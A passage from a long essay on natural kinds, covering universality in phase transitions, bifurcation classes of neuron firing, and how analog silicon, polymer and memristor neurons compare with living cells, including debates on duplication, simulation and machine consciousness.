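where ε is the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature, and β is a constant. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids relative to their critical values and found that they all fell on a single curve.

A magnet also has a critical temperature, at which it loses its magnetization. If each atom's magnetism can point in only two opposite directions, the magnetization fades by the same rule, and with the same β, as the density difference in the fluid. Batterman's figures for β, from 1971, are 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for a model of such a magnet. Physicists now put both at about 0.326. Coming eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves both the density difference in the fluid and the magnet's magnetization. In a model magnetic film one atom thick, β is 1/8, and the same step reduces the magnetization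 by less than a quarter.

This agreement between unlike materials is called *universality*. Close to the critical point, droplets of vapour contain droplets of liquid, which contain smaller droplets of vapour, and so on. The physicist Leo Kadanoff found a way to use a similar pattern in magnets, where each atom can be drawn as an arrow. In one version, the theorist divides the atoms into blocks of nine, replaces each block with one arrow that points the way most of the nine point, shrinks the picture until the arrows are as close together as before, and repeats the process. Each round discards some detail about the individual atoms. Materials with different atoms eventually reach the same description, and β depends only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order, such as whether the arrows have two possible directions or many.

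*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) explains such patterns by showing that the details in which the systems differ are irrelevant. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger object that naming what the systems have in common, here the dimensions and the symmetry, is enough. Batterman answers that someone still has to show why those two features matter and the others don't. He is right that a list of shared features wouldn't tell a physicist which of them to rely on when studying a new fluid.

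Universality is good evidence that a natural kind doesn't need one mechanism behind it. A physicist can predict the critical exponent β for an untested fluid, even though no mechanism keeps fluids and magnets alike. She can't predict the fluid's critical temperature this way. Water molecules and magnetic atoms interact very differently, and boiling is a different physical change from losing magnetization. The materials therefore don't obey the same equations in every detail, and they agree only at a coarse grain and only near their critical points.

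### How a neuron begins to fire

Neuroscientists also group neurons by a feature of their dynamics. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin passed steady currents through nerve fibres from crabs. Some fibres began firing very slowly and sped up smoothly as he increased the current. Others started abruptly at a high rate that then changed little. Izhikevich's *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* (2007) treats the start of firing as a *bifurcation*, a change in what a system can do in the long run when some quantity, here the current, passes a critical value.

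Before a *saddle-node bifurcation*, the neuron has a stable resting voltage and, a little above it, a threshold. A small push dies away, and a push past the threshold sets off a spike. Increasing the current moves the resting voltage and the threshold towards each other until they meet and disappear, which leaves the neuron nowhere to rest. It fires, returns to where the resting voltage used to be, creeps past and fires again. Near the critical current, mathematicians can reduce the equations of any such neuron to

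dv/dt = b + v²

where v is a rescaled voltage and b is proportional to the current in excess of the critical value. When v is close to zero it changes very slowly, and crossing the whole range takes a time of π/√b. The firing rate therefore grows as the square root of the excess current, so a neuron that fires 5 times a second will fire about 10 times a second when the excess is four times as large. Which ion channels the neuron has makes no difference to this rule. The exception is a neuron whose spikes return by a route that misses the slow region, because it can start at a high rate.

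In a *Hopf bifurcation*, the resting voltage remains an equilibrium but becomes unstable. Below the critical current, a small disturbance makes the voltage swing around its resting value and then settle. The swings last longer as the current increases. Above the critical value they grow, and the neuron begins firing at a rate close to that of the swings, never very slowly. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid's nerve fibre behave this way.

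Knowing the bifurcation lets an experimenter predict how the neuron will respond to inputs she hasn't tried. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, a neuron is an *integrator*. It adds up its inputs, so two excitatory pulses are most likely to make it fire when they arrive close together. Near a Hopf bifurcation, it is a *resonator*. If its voltage swings 50 times a second, two pulses 20 milliseconds apart may make it fire, while two pulses 10 milliseconds apart partly cancel. An inhibitory pulse can also trigger a spike, because the voltage rebounds past its resting value. These predictions hold for weak inputs near the critical current, and a neuron far from that current may not behave in either way.

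### Objections to kinds based on dynamics

Kinds defined by shared equations support inferences about dynamics and little else. A chemist who identifies a metal as copper can predict its density, its melting point and how it reacts with acid. An engineer who identifies something as a damped oscillator can't tell from that alone whether it conducts electricity. This narrowness hardly disqualifies such kinds, because many useful categories are narrow. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, treats naturalness as a matter of degree, measured by how well a kind supports inferences. By that standard, oscillators are a less natural kind than copper but a much more natural one than an arbitrary collection of objects.

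A more troubling objection is that the inferences may not be inductive. If an engineer already knows that a circuit obeys the oscillator's equation, she can derive its resonance from that equation and learns nothing more by studying springs. Jantzen's test partly answers this objection, since it can give scientists grounds for pooling data from two systems before they know the equation of either. The neuron classes also help, because an experimenter can observe a slow start to firing and predict the response to paired pulses without writing down an equation for that cell.

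Another objection is that one system can belong to many kinds of this sort. For example, Jantzen treats the onset of turbulence as a change in the form of a fluid's dynamics. In 2008 Klaus Stiefel, Boris Gutkin and Terrence Sejnowski reported that a drug that acts like acetylcholine changed some cortical neurons' responses from a pattern typical of resonators to one typical of integrators. The objection assumes that a thing should have only one place in a single scheme of classification. But chemists already group carbon-14 with other carbon atoms because of the compounds it forms, while physicists group it with radioactive atoms of other elements because it is radioactive too.

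People who classify systems by mechanism rather than by equations draw different boundaries between kinds. They commonly split a kind if different mechanisms turn out to produce the same cluster of properties. This rule would separate two integrators with different ion channels, and a pharmacologist would have good reason to follow it, since a drug that blocks a channel can silence only neurons that have that channel. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention partly determines which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where a mechanism ends. A physiologist may count two slightly different potassium channels as one mechanism, while a geneticist counts them as two. Classifying by mechanism therefore involves choices about grain and boundaries, just as classifying by equations involves choices about variables.

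### Pluralism about kinds

Many philosophers accept that science needs more than one set of categories. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, describes this *pluralism* as the view that many ways of grouping things are equally valid and suit different projects. She adds that classification is still not supposed to be "anything goes". Scientific practice gives pluralism some support, since physicists, physiologists and pharmacologists make successful predictions with categories that cut across one another. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) starts from the complaint that philosophers pay too little attention to how scientists classify.

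Not everyone accepts that human purposes have such a large role. In *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, Serpico and Guala (2025) argue that kinds are things that follow distinct and robust paths after a bifurcation in their development, which would give kinds boundaries that nobody chose. A neuron's critical current is also such a boundary, but the experimenter chose to vary the current. If she had changed the potassium outside the cell instead, the same neuron might have started firing through a different bifurcation.

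If pluralism is right, whether the circuit duplicates the spring depends on which kind is meant. "Damped oscillator" and "spring" are both useful enough categories to count as natural kinds, and the circuit belongs only to the first. Once someone names the kind, the answer depends only on what the circuit does. Pluralism still excludes kinds invented so that a copy counts as a duplicate, such as a class containing only storms and the programs that forecast them, because learning that storms flood streets gives no reason to expect the programs to do so.

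Pluralism about natural kinds is harder to accept for experience. Two scientists who classify neural signals differently can each keep the scheme that suits their work, but whether a patient is in pain doesn't depend on which scheme her doctors find useful. Suppose a copy of her brain has the same dynamics but different chemistry. A pluralist can say that one legitimate scheme groups the copy's states with hers and another doesn't, but that leaves open whether the copy is in pain.

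## How analog silicon neurons work and how closely they match living ones

In *A silicon neuron* (1991), Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas described a chip on which transistors acted as a nerve cell's ion channels. They reported that the circuit ran in real time and used little power, and that many such neurons could fit on one chip.

Designers of silicon neurons chose transistors partly for their physics. A transistor passes a current between two terminals, and the voltage on a third terminal controls how much. Silicon neurons often run their transistors at such low voltages that very little current flows, because only the electrons with the most heat energy can cross an energy barrier. Raising the control voltage lowers the barrier, so every extra 36 millivolts or so multiplies the current by about 2.7.

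Voltage opens ion channels in a similar way, because charged parts of the channel protein must cross an energy barrier before the pore can open. But channels are more sensitive to voltage than transistors are. Hodgkin and Huxley found that a rise of 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance of the squid's nerve fibre by 2.7. The mechanisms also differ, because voltage in a membrane moves the channel protein and ions then flow through the open pore, whereas in a transistor it acts on the barrier that the electrons must cross.

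### From a capacitor to a spike

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, describe a circuit with separate sodium and potassium parts and derive its equations. It produces a spike as follows:

1. A capacitor holds the voltage that plays the membrane's part. An input current of 10 picoamperes into a capacitor of 1 picofarad raises this voltage by 10 millivolts per millisecond, a rate that is also realistic for a neuron.
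2. A leak circuit pulls the voltage back towards a resting value, so the effect of a weak input dies away.
3. A second, smaller capacitor holds a slightly delayed copy of the voltage. As the copy passes a threshold, a "sodium" current switches on and adds charge to the main capacitor. This raises the voltage, which increases the current further.
4. Two slower copies catch up. One switches the sodium current off, and the other switches on a "potassium" current that drains the main capacitor.
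5. The voltage falls, the copies fall after it, and the circuit can fire again.

The delays depend on how fast the small capacitors charge. For a capacitor of 1 picofarad, a current of 260 picoamperes gives a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and a thousandth of that current gives 100 milliseconds. The chip contains no sodium or potassium. Electrons carry all the currents, and the "sodium" and "potassium" currents are named only for the roles they play.

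Many silicon neurons are simpler. In the Axon-Hillock circuit, which the engineer Carver Mead described in 1989, a capacitor charges until an amplifier switches, and the amplifier then empties the capacitor. Engineers call this an *integrate-and-fire* neuron. It produces spikes at reasonable times but has no separate parts for the sodium and potassium currents.

Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, describe a compromise, the neuron circuit of a chip from Heidelberg called BrainScaleS-2. It follows this equation:

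C dV/dt = leak + exponential term − w + I

The exponential term grows ever faster as the voltage rises, so it drives the voltage up as sodium does in a cell. A single transistor can supply this term because its current is exponential at low voltages. The current w builds up over several spikes and makes the neuron fire less often. When the voltage reaches a set level, the circuit resets it, so no potassium-like current has to bring it down.

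### The cell's equations and the circuit's

In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, with currents into the cell counted as positive, the membrane equation is

C dV/dt = g_Na m³h (E_Na − V) + g_K n⁴ (E_K − V) + g_L (E_L − V) + I

The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and state how far the channels' gates have opened. For the circuit, Abu-Hassan and colleagues derive

C dV/dt = [I_m − I_h]₊ − I_n + I_L tanh(β_L(E_L − V)) + αI + I_dark

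The symbol [ ]₊ means the current is zero whenever I_h is larger than I_m. Tanh rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off.

| Part | Cell | Circuit | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | C dV/dt | C dV/dt | Same form, since both are capacitors |
| Sodium | g_Na m³h (E_Na − V) | [I_m − I_h]₊ | Approximate: the circuit subtracts where the cell's equation multiplies |
| Potassium | g_K n⁴ (E_K − V) | −I_n | Approximate: the circuit has no E_K |
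| Leak | g_L (E_L − V) | I_L tanh(β_L(E_L − V)) | Close near E_L, too weak further away |
| Input | I | αI | Same, apart from scale |
| Transistor leakage | none | I_dark | No counterpart, but only about 10 picoamperes |

The chip maps the neuron's voltage range, −100 to +45 millivolts, onto 0 to 1.8 volts, so each millivolt in the cell becomes 12.4 millivolts on the chip. A resting voltage of −65 millivolts becomes about 0.43 volts. With a typical setting, when the voltage is 8 millivolts from rest on the cell's scale, the leak circuit passes only about two thirds of the current that a simple conductance would.

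The missing E_K is a larger departure. In a cell, the potassium current shrinks as the voltage approaches E_K and reverses beyond it. The circuit's potassium current depends only on a delayed copy of the voltage, so it stops because the copy falls, not because the voltage has reached a balance point. The resulting curve can look much the same, but E_K in a cell depends on the potassium concentrations inside and outside, and the circuit's equation has no term that depends on them.

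The circuit's gates also apply two steps in the opposite order from the Hodgkin–Huxley model. In the model, the voltage sets a target for each gate through an S-shaped curve, and the gate then moves towards that target with a delay. The circuit delays the voltage first, then applies the S-shaped curve. The order hardly matters when the voltage changes slowly, but it matters more during a spike.

The physics of the transistors also fixes how steep that S-shaped curve is, but the steepness varies between types of ion channel. Abu-Hassan and colleagues solved this by adding the outputs of several small circuits with different thresholds. With nine circuits, they closely reproduced the measured curve of a potassium channel from a rat's thalamus.

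The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are only an approximation, since nobody knows the exact equations of a living neuron. An analog silicon neuron could therefore depart from them without necessarily being a worse model of the cell.

### "Emulation" and "simulation"

Digital chips can also run neuron models, and engineers call many of these chips silicon neurons. *Simple Cortical and Thalamic Neuron Models for Digital Arithmetic Circuit Implementation* mentions a chip with a million neurons and 5.4 billion transistors that consumes 63 milliwatts. The chip stores each neuron's voltage as a number and updates it by arithmetic.

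Adding a little charge to the capacitor of an analog neuron brings the neuron slightly closer to firing. Adding the same charge to a memory cell in a digital chip that simulates a neuron usually does nothing, but if it flips a bit, the stored value of the neuron's voltage may change by a tiny amount or by half its range, depending on which bit it was.

Digital neurons are more uniform than analog ones. *Piecewise quadratic neuron model* lists fabrication mismatch and sensitivity to temperature as the main technical problems of analog neurons. No two transistors are exactly alike, so neurons with identical designs behave differently until someone adjusts them. On BrainScaleS-2, each neuron has 16 adjustable currents and 8 adjustable voltages. After automatic calibration, all 128 neurons that Billaudelle and colleagues tested produced the intended firing patterns, such as regular bursts or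 a delayed start, with slight differences in the number and timing of spikes. The neurons closely matched the mathematical model, but the test did not compare them with recordings from cells.

Engineers who build analog neurons usually say their circuits *emulate* a neuron. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the circuits of the first BrainScaleS system emulate neuron dynamics "instead of numerically computing them" as conventional simulation does. A patent titled *Silicon neuron* claims that its circuit emulates a neuron "directly in its device physics, rather than by modelling a mathematical abstraction".

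The second half of the patent's claim probably does not hold for the whole field. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) calls BrainScaleS a "simulation engine" and says its goal is to implement the equations of neuroscientists' models and reproduce the results of numerical simulations as faithfully as possible. The BrainScaleS circuit therefore has to match a mathematical abstraction. Engineers also use simulation to check the emulation. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes simulating the circuits with random manufacturing variations to verify that they will work as intended.

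"Emulation" therefore describes how the hardware works and indicates little about how closely it resembles a cell. The term may also apply to only part of a chip. In BrainScaleS-2, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), analog circuits produce the dynamics of the neurons and synapses, but spikes travel between neurons as digital messages. The neurons also run 1,000 times faster than living ones, and those in the first BrainScaleS system ran 10,000 times faster. This speed is useful for studying slow changes such as learning, but a chip running that fast couldn't replace a cell in a hybrid circuit.

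### Fitting a circuit to living neurons

Abu-Hassan and colleagues compared their equations with living cells. They recorded from neurons in brain slices from young rats, using CA1 neurons from the hippocampus and neurons from the part of the brainstem that generates the breathing rhythm. They used drugs to block most of the signals from neighbouring cells.

An electrode injected 60 different 10-second patterns of current into each neuron. The patterns mixed steps of various sizes with chaotic oscillations to activate both fast and slow channels. Steady currents would have made a poor test because random fluctuations shift a neuron's spikes, so it doesn't respond to the same step in the same way twice.

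A computer then adjusted the settings in the circuit's equations until they reproduced a little under one second of the recorded voltage. The CA1 neuron's model had six types of current, and the breathing neuron's had five. With the settings fixed, the researchers used the equations to predict each neuron's response to currents not used in the fitting.

The reported agreement between the predicted voltage and the recordings was 94 to 97 per cent. This figure is 100 per cent minus the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the full voltage range. At 94 per cent agreement, the typical error is therefore nearly 9 millivolts on the cell's scale.

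A poor model can score highly on this measure, because a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. If a neuron fires ten times a second, and each spike is a triangle 100 millivolts high and 2 milliseconds wide, a model that matched the voltage between spikes exactly but never fired would also score about 94 per cent.

Spike timing is a harder test. Abu-Hassan and colleagues measured how well it matched with a coincidence factor, which is 100 per cent when every spike matches and about zero when spikes match no more often than they would by chance. In the examples they show, the factor was 29 and 43 per cent for the CA1 neuron, and 56 and 71 per cent for the breathing neuron. It was 91 and 97 per cent when they fitted a three-channel version of the circuit to voltages generated by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

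The circuit's equations can match the standard model very closely, and the poorer match with cells probably comes from factors missing from both sets of equations. One is the neuron's randomness. Researchers could measure how much of the mismatch it explains by injecting the same pattern into a neuron twice and scoring the second response against the first. Another is the cell's shape. The researchers injected current into the cell body and treated the neuron as a single compartment, but in a brain most signals arrive on the neuron's branches, the dendrites, which have calcium channels and can produce their own spikes.

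The researchers compared the circuit with living neurons by solving its equations on an ordinary computer and checking the results against the recordings. They separately tested a real chip against equations with only three types of current, and its voltage followed the predictions closely apart from small timing errors. Their claim that a chip can respond like a living neuron therefore combines two results, because they did not compare a chip directly with living neurons.

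In the chip test, the researchers also tried to recover the chip's settings from its voltage alone, as they had to do with the cells. They got some settings to within 4 per cent, but they estimated the strength of one sodium current at 9.7 when they had set it to 5. Even with that error, the equations predicted the chip's voltage well. So, as with Prinz, Bucher and Marder's models of the lobster's pyloric circuit, a matching voltage doesn't show that the currents inside match too.

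Even so, the method improves on adjusting circuits by hand, and the circuits need very little energy. The breathing neuron's circuit used 139 nanowatts while firing 240 times a second, which makes it suitable for implants such as pacemakers that follow the patient's breathing.

### Artificial neurons that use ions

Silicon neurons respond only to electrical input, while a living neuron also responds to the ions and neurotransmitters around it. Some engineers have therefore replaced silicon with *organic electrochemical transistors*, in which a film of conducting polymer touches a salt solution. A voltage pushes ions from the solution into the film, which changes how well the film conducts.

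Harikesh, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Organic electrochemical neurons and synapses with ion mediated spiking*, printed such transistors and connected them as an Axon-Hillock circuit that runs on less than 0.6 volts. The review *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* explains that the circuit's firing rate depends on both the input current and the concentration of ions in the solution. When Harikesh and Yang's team attached the circuit to a Venus flytrap, a strong input made it fire fast enough to close the trap, but a weak one did not.

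The circuit's response to ions is real, because no programmer had to write it in. But the circuit has no separate sodium and potassium currents, and its spike comes from an amplifier that switches and resets.

*Ion-tunable antiambipolarity in mixed ion–electron conducting polymers enables biorealistic organic electrochemical neurons* (2023) describes a later device from the same group that is closer to the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Its polymer is "antiambipolar", meaning that as the control voltage rises, it first conducts better and then worse. A sodium channel similarly opens when the voltage rises and then shuts off. A second transistor switches on after a delay, as potassium channels do. The device can fire nearly 100 times a second, and ions, amino acids and neurotransmitters in the solution all affect its firing. Like other transistors that work in water, it has to run at about a volt or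 less, because higher voltages would start to break the water down.

Ions in a polymer also move slowly. In *An organic artificial cardiomyocyte*, Gao, Ji and colleagues used this slowness to imitate a heart muscle cell, whose currents change too gradually for most solid-state electronics to reproduce.

In all these devices, ions control the current, but electrons or similar electronic charges carry it through the polymer. A neuron's spike is itself a movement of ions across the membrane, powered by the cell's metabolism instead of an electrical supply.

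### Memristors and protein nanowires

Other recent devices are based on a *memristor*, a component whose resistance depends on the past voltages and currents through it. In a common type, silver atoms form a thin filament across a gap when the voltage gets high enough. The filament lets current through, then breaks up when the voltage drops. If the memristor is connected in parallel with a charging capacitor, the capacitor discharges suddenly each time a filament forms, which produces a spike.

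USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* calls such a device a "physical replication of the biological process", unlike earlier artificial neurons that were "solely mathematical equations". That description of earlier neurons doesn't fit Mahowald and Douglas's chip, which already had a physical voltage that spiked. Moving silver atoms resemble moving ions more than a transistor's electrons do, but the atoms only open and close the path along which electrons carry most of the current.

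The randomness with which filaments form can be useful. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* compares a silver memristor neuron with recordings from three areas of the cortex in awake macaques. The researchers made the same device reproduce the irregular firing typical of each area by changing the applied voltage, the temperature or the circuit. They matched the overall firing pattern, which is a looser test than predicting when a particular neuron will fire in response to a particular input.

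Most artificial neurons have used voltages about ten times as large as a living neuron's. Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and their colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst removed much of this difference in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025). Their memristor contains protein nanowires, thin conducting threads harvested from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* that help silver filaments form. Refractor reports that the memristor switches at about 60 millivolts with a current of about 1.7 nanoamperes, and that the artificial neuron's spikes reach 0.1 volts. The energy of each spike and the firing rate are also in a living neuron's range.

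The device doesn't respond to chemicals by itself, so the researchers connected it to sensors for ions and neurotransmitters, whose signals change its firing. A neuron needs no separate sensors to respond to chemicals, because its receptors are in the same membrane that produces the spike. The researchers also connected the device to a living cell, and it processed the cell's electrical signals as they arrived. The device's nanowires are made of protein, but they don't work as ion channels.

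In April 2026, Mark Hersam's group published a printable artificial neuron that can produce single spikes, regular series and bursts. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that when the researchers sent the device's signals to slices of a mouse's brain, the mouse's neurons fired at the same pace as the device. This is promising for implants, but it is weak evidence that the device resembles a neuron, because living cells also follow the pulses of a pacemaker or a cochlear implant.

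Most neurons affect one another by releasing neurotransmitters, but few of these devices do. One exception, an artificial neuron built in Singapore in 2022, detects dopamine with a carbon sensor, processes the signal with a memristor, and then warms a gel that releases more dopamine. The gel can release only the dopamine loaded into it, whereas a neuron makes its own and takes much of it back for reuse.

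## How each criterion classifies analog silicon neurons

To classify an analog silicon neuron, we first need a target kind. The table below uses *neural signalling* in its narrow, electrical sense, which means taking in electrical input and producing timed voltage spikes that affect other cells. It compares four items:

- a *silicon neuron*, a transistor circuit with separate sodium and potassium parts that runs at the speed of a living cell
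- an *ion-based neuron*, the polymer device of 2023 whose firing depends partly on the ions and neurotransmitters in a salt solution
- a *simulation*, a digital program that solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations step by step
- the same *simulation with electrodes*, which measure a living cell's voltage and deliver the calculated current in time to affect it

| Criterion | Silicon neuron | Ion-based neuron | Simulation | Simulation with electrodes |
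|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same equations | Passes within its working range: its voltage follows a close approximation | Partly passes: its currents rise and fall in a similar order, but the polymer follows different equations | Disputed: it calculates the voltage, and no single voltage in it follows the curve | Disputed for the program, as before; the living cell obeys its own equations |
| Same quantities | Partly passes: it has real voltages and currents, but electrons replace ions | Passes more fully: ion concentrations matter too, but electronic charges carry the spike | Fails: patterns of digits stand for the voltage | Partly passes: real current enters the cell, but the model neuron's voltage is still a number |
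| Same causal powers | Depends on grain: it can drive other circuits, but needs electrodes to drive cells and has no chemical effects | Depends on grain: it also responds to chemicals, but releases none | Fails: it can't excite or inhibit a cell | Passes for controlling when a cell fires; fails for chemical effects |
| Same organization | Passes at a coarse grain: its parts affect one another in the right pattern | Passes at a coarser grain: it has fewer parts than a neuron has currents | Passes at the same grain as the silicon neuron: its stored variables affect one another in that pattern | Passes, and the pattern now includes a living cell |

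### Obeying the equations or calculating them

The silicon neuron works over a narrower range of voltages than a living cell. Physiologists sometimes hold a cell at +60 millivolts to measure potassium currents, which would correspond to almost 2 volts on the chip, more than its supply provides. Neurons don't reach such voltages in ordinary signalling, so this failure doesn't count against the circuit here.

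The program is harder to classify. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) proposes a definition of duplication that combines several of the criteria. For Brinz, a scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation, which states what measurable properties the variables stand for and what causal processes change them. A simulation only has to match the mathematics, while a duplicate must also have those properties, and they must change through those processes.

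His example is a model of a forest fire on a grid, in which each burning tree sets fire to its neighbours at the next step. Students could act this out with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the students carry the fire from square to square. If they instead use matches placed close enough to light one another, the fire spreads by heat, and the matches duplicate the forest fire relative to that model.

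This definition, applied to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, excludes both the silicon neuron and the program, because the model describes ions passing through channels. But Brinz relaxes the definition for computations, which don't require a particular material. Any measurable property will do if it rises and falls in proportion to the variable it represents and the parts are connected as the model specifies. An analog circuit can meet this standard, but he argues that a digital memory can't, because when a simulated neuron's activity doubles, one pattern of high and low voltages replaces another and no voltage doubles.

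One could object that the stored number doubles and depends only on the computer's physical state. Brinz replies that a pattern of bits represents a large or small number only under a coding scheme. Under a different scheme, the same pattern could represent a smaller number, whereas a hotter gas is hotter on every temperature scale.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. When a computer adds two whole numbers, its circuits carry from one binary place to the next, which makes each place worth twice the one before it. If someone reads the memory with an arbitrary new code, the outputs will no longer be the sums of the inputs. The wiring therefore gives the stored numbers an order that doesn't depend entirely on the reader.

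The program passes if a physical variable can be a combination of many voltages, as with the simulated spring, and fails if the variable must be the amount of a single quantity.

### Voltages that represent something else

The silicon neuron and the living cell share voltage in the straightforward sense that either could change the other's voltage through a wire in the cell and circuitry to scale the voltage down. But electrons carry the current in the wire and ions carry it in the cell, so the current has to change from one kind to the other at the wire's surface.

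A given amount of positive charge raises the membrane voltage equally whether it arrives as sodium or as calcium. But in many neurons, calcium that enters during spikes also builds up inside the cell and opens potassium channels that slow the firing.

A designer can imitate calcium's effect on a neuron's firing by adding a second capacitor that gains a little charge with every spike and slowly loses it. As its voltage rises, the circuit fires less often. This voltage rises and falls as the calcium concentration does, but it isn't a concentration, so it represents the calcium in the same way that a voltage in an analog computer might represent a drug in the blood. Other voltages in the circuit represent how many channel gates are open. One chip can therefore duplicate a neuron's membrane voltage while only simulating its calcium.

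The ion-based neuron is closer to a cell in this respect, since adding ions to its solution changes its firing directly.

### Acting on living cells

Neither a silicon neuron on a laboratory bench nor a program can make a muscle contract. With electrodes and the right timing, both can make living cells fire or stay silent, as the hybrid circuits showed, so whether the device is analog or digital matters little for this power.

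Even without electrodes, the silicon neuron has some causal powers that the program lacks. Its voltage can push current directly into a neighbouring circuit, much as current passes between living neurons through electrical synapses. The silicon neuron shares this power with living neurons if the target kind includes direct electrical effects. But most neurons also communicate chemically, which the silicon neuron can't do.

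Ion-based devices have achieved partial chemical contact with living cells. In 2020 Scott Keene and colleagues connected an organic device directly to living cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed how well the device conducted, which Brinz describes as a form of synaptic plasticity, the strengthening or weakening of connections with use. The device had no dopamine to release, so dopamine carried signals only from the cells to the device.

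### Organization gives analog hardware no advantage

Chalmers's criterion requires parts that affect one another in the right pattern. In the silicon neuron, the membrane voltage affects the sodium current, which changes the voltage. In a step-by-step program, the stored voltage affects the stored sodium current, which affects the next voltage. If an experimenter forces the sodium current to zero, the spike disappears in both. The criterion therefore classifies the two the same way at this level of detail.

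Brinz disagrees, at least about networks. He argues that in a digital simulation, the capacitors that store the activity of two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those of two unconnected neurons. He is right about direct contact, because the processor reads from and writes to all of them. But if an experimenter changes one neuron's stored activity, the program will change the stored activity of the neurons connected to it and not of the others, so connected neurons are causally linked through the processor. Brinz's objection works only if the organization has to consist of direct physical links, which Chalmers doesn't require.

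Another way to favour analog hardware is to make continuity part of the organization. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that someone can believe that consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny it to every digital system, by holding that the computation must be at least partly analog. This position is consistent, but it needs a reason to think that continuity makes a difference.

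Chalmers's point about background noise makes such a reason hard to find. Suppose random fluctuations blur a neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts. Over a range of 145 millivolts, that leaves about 1,450 levels the cell could reliably distinguish, and 11 bits can represent 2,048. A defender of analog computation would have to show that finer differences matter anyway, or that experience depends on the continuous quantity itself and not on its effects. The second option is a version of the quantities criterion.

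Kanai and Ma leave open how analog silicon neurons should be classified. They apply the same test of organization to analog, digital, neuromorphic and hybrid systems. If consciousness depended on precise continuous dynamics, they say, any measure of how closely a copy matches the original would have to include the continuous variables. If it depended on physics that no computer can calculate, ordinary digital systems might fail, and analog ones would still need to be examined individually.

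### What people have claimed about neuromorphic hardware

Hardware is *neuromorphic* if it imitates some feature of nervous systems. Much of it is digital, so a claim about neuromorphic chips may not apply to analog ones.

Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi deny that a conventional computer could have a brain's experience by simulating it, but they think neuromorphic hardware may have an advantage because of its wiring. Koch has written that such hardware could in principle be different if its physical parts affected one another as densely as neurons do. This argument applies the organization criterion to the hardware instead of the program. It doesn't favour continuous voltages as such, since integrated information theory applies equally to networks of on–off units. It also gives little advantage to a single silicon neuron, because the advantage comes from how a whole network is connected.

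*From cacophony to hierarchy* takes a similar view of what theories based on physical causal structure would require. Conventional machines keep memory and processor separate and move data between them on a fixed schedule. Neuromorphic chips can combine the two, for example by using memristors that both store a connection's strength and carry its signal. The paper considers genuine physical integration more likely in such chips, but doesn't claim that any existing chip is conscious. It also suggests that conventional hardware might qualify if analyzed at the level of larger modules instead of transistors. The modules would have to share a common state, and cutting the links between them would have to destroy the system's overall coherence, not just slightly reduce its performance.

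The paper describes neuromorphic neurons as having no central clock and being in continuous causal contact with the rest of the system. This description doesn't fit BrainScaleS-2 very well, because its neurons exchange digital messages.

Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley (2022) rely on quantities instead. They start from panpsychism, the view that experience or some precursor of it exists in the basic constituents of matter. They argue that both the brain and experience represent loudness by amount, because as a sound gets louder, some neurons fire faster and we experience the sound as louder. They conclude that brains may produce unified experience by manipulating physical magnitudes, and that digital computers may be unable to produce it because they represent amounts with digits.

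A silicon neuron represents by amount, so this objection would not apply to it. That isn't evidence that it has experiences, and few people who reject panpsychism will accept the argument's starting point. The example of firing rate also makes the boundary less clear, because a digital chip that sends out more pulses per second for a louder sound has a physical magnitude that grows with loudness too.

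Seth gives much less weight to voltages. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on the current path but would become more plausible as machines became more brain-like or life-like. His criterion is fine-grained causal powers, possibly including those of metabolism. A silicon neuron is more brain-like than a weather program but no more alive. The carbon in a polymer neuron doesn't make it more life-like, because the polymer doesn't maintain or rebuild itself.

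*From cacophony to hierarchy* also describes the *biological computationalism* of Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, which comes closer to a test for analog chips. They think consciousness may need computation that uses continuous values and in which processes at different scales, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, can't be separated. A silicon neuron uses continuous values, but engineers normally try to keep the scales separate. For example, when a chip's temperature changes how its neurons fire, they treat the change as an error to correct.

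In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) calls a system *practically medium independent* if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do, and people could implement that description in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. Current neural network models can run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemical signalling, so they don't account for everything the brain does. A model that included every relevant molecule might do so, but running it would take far more resources than people realistically have.

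Chirimuuta's main argument is about evolution. An arm used only as "up" or "down" can send two signals. An arm held at various angles can send many more, but that code depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to another object. Using more of a material's properties therefore saves resources but ties the system to that material. Brains evolved under tight energy limits, and the human brain runs on about 17 watts, compared with about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. She infers that brains must exploit the peculiarities of living cells, and that neuromorphic engineering would have to merge with synthetic biology to match everything brains do.

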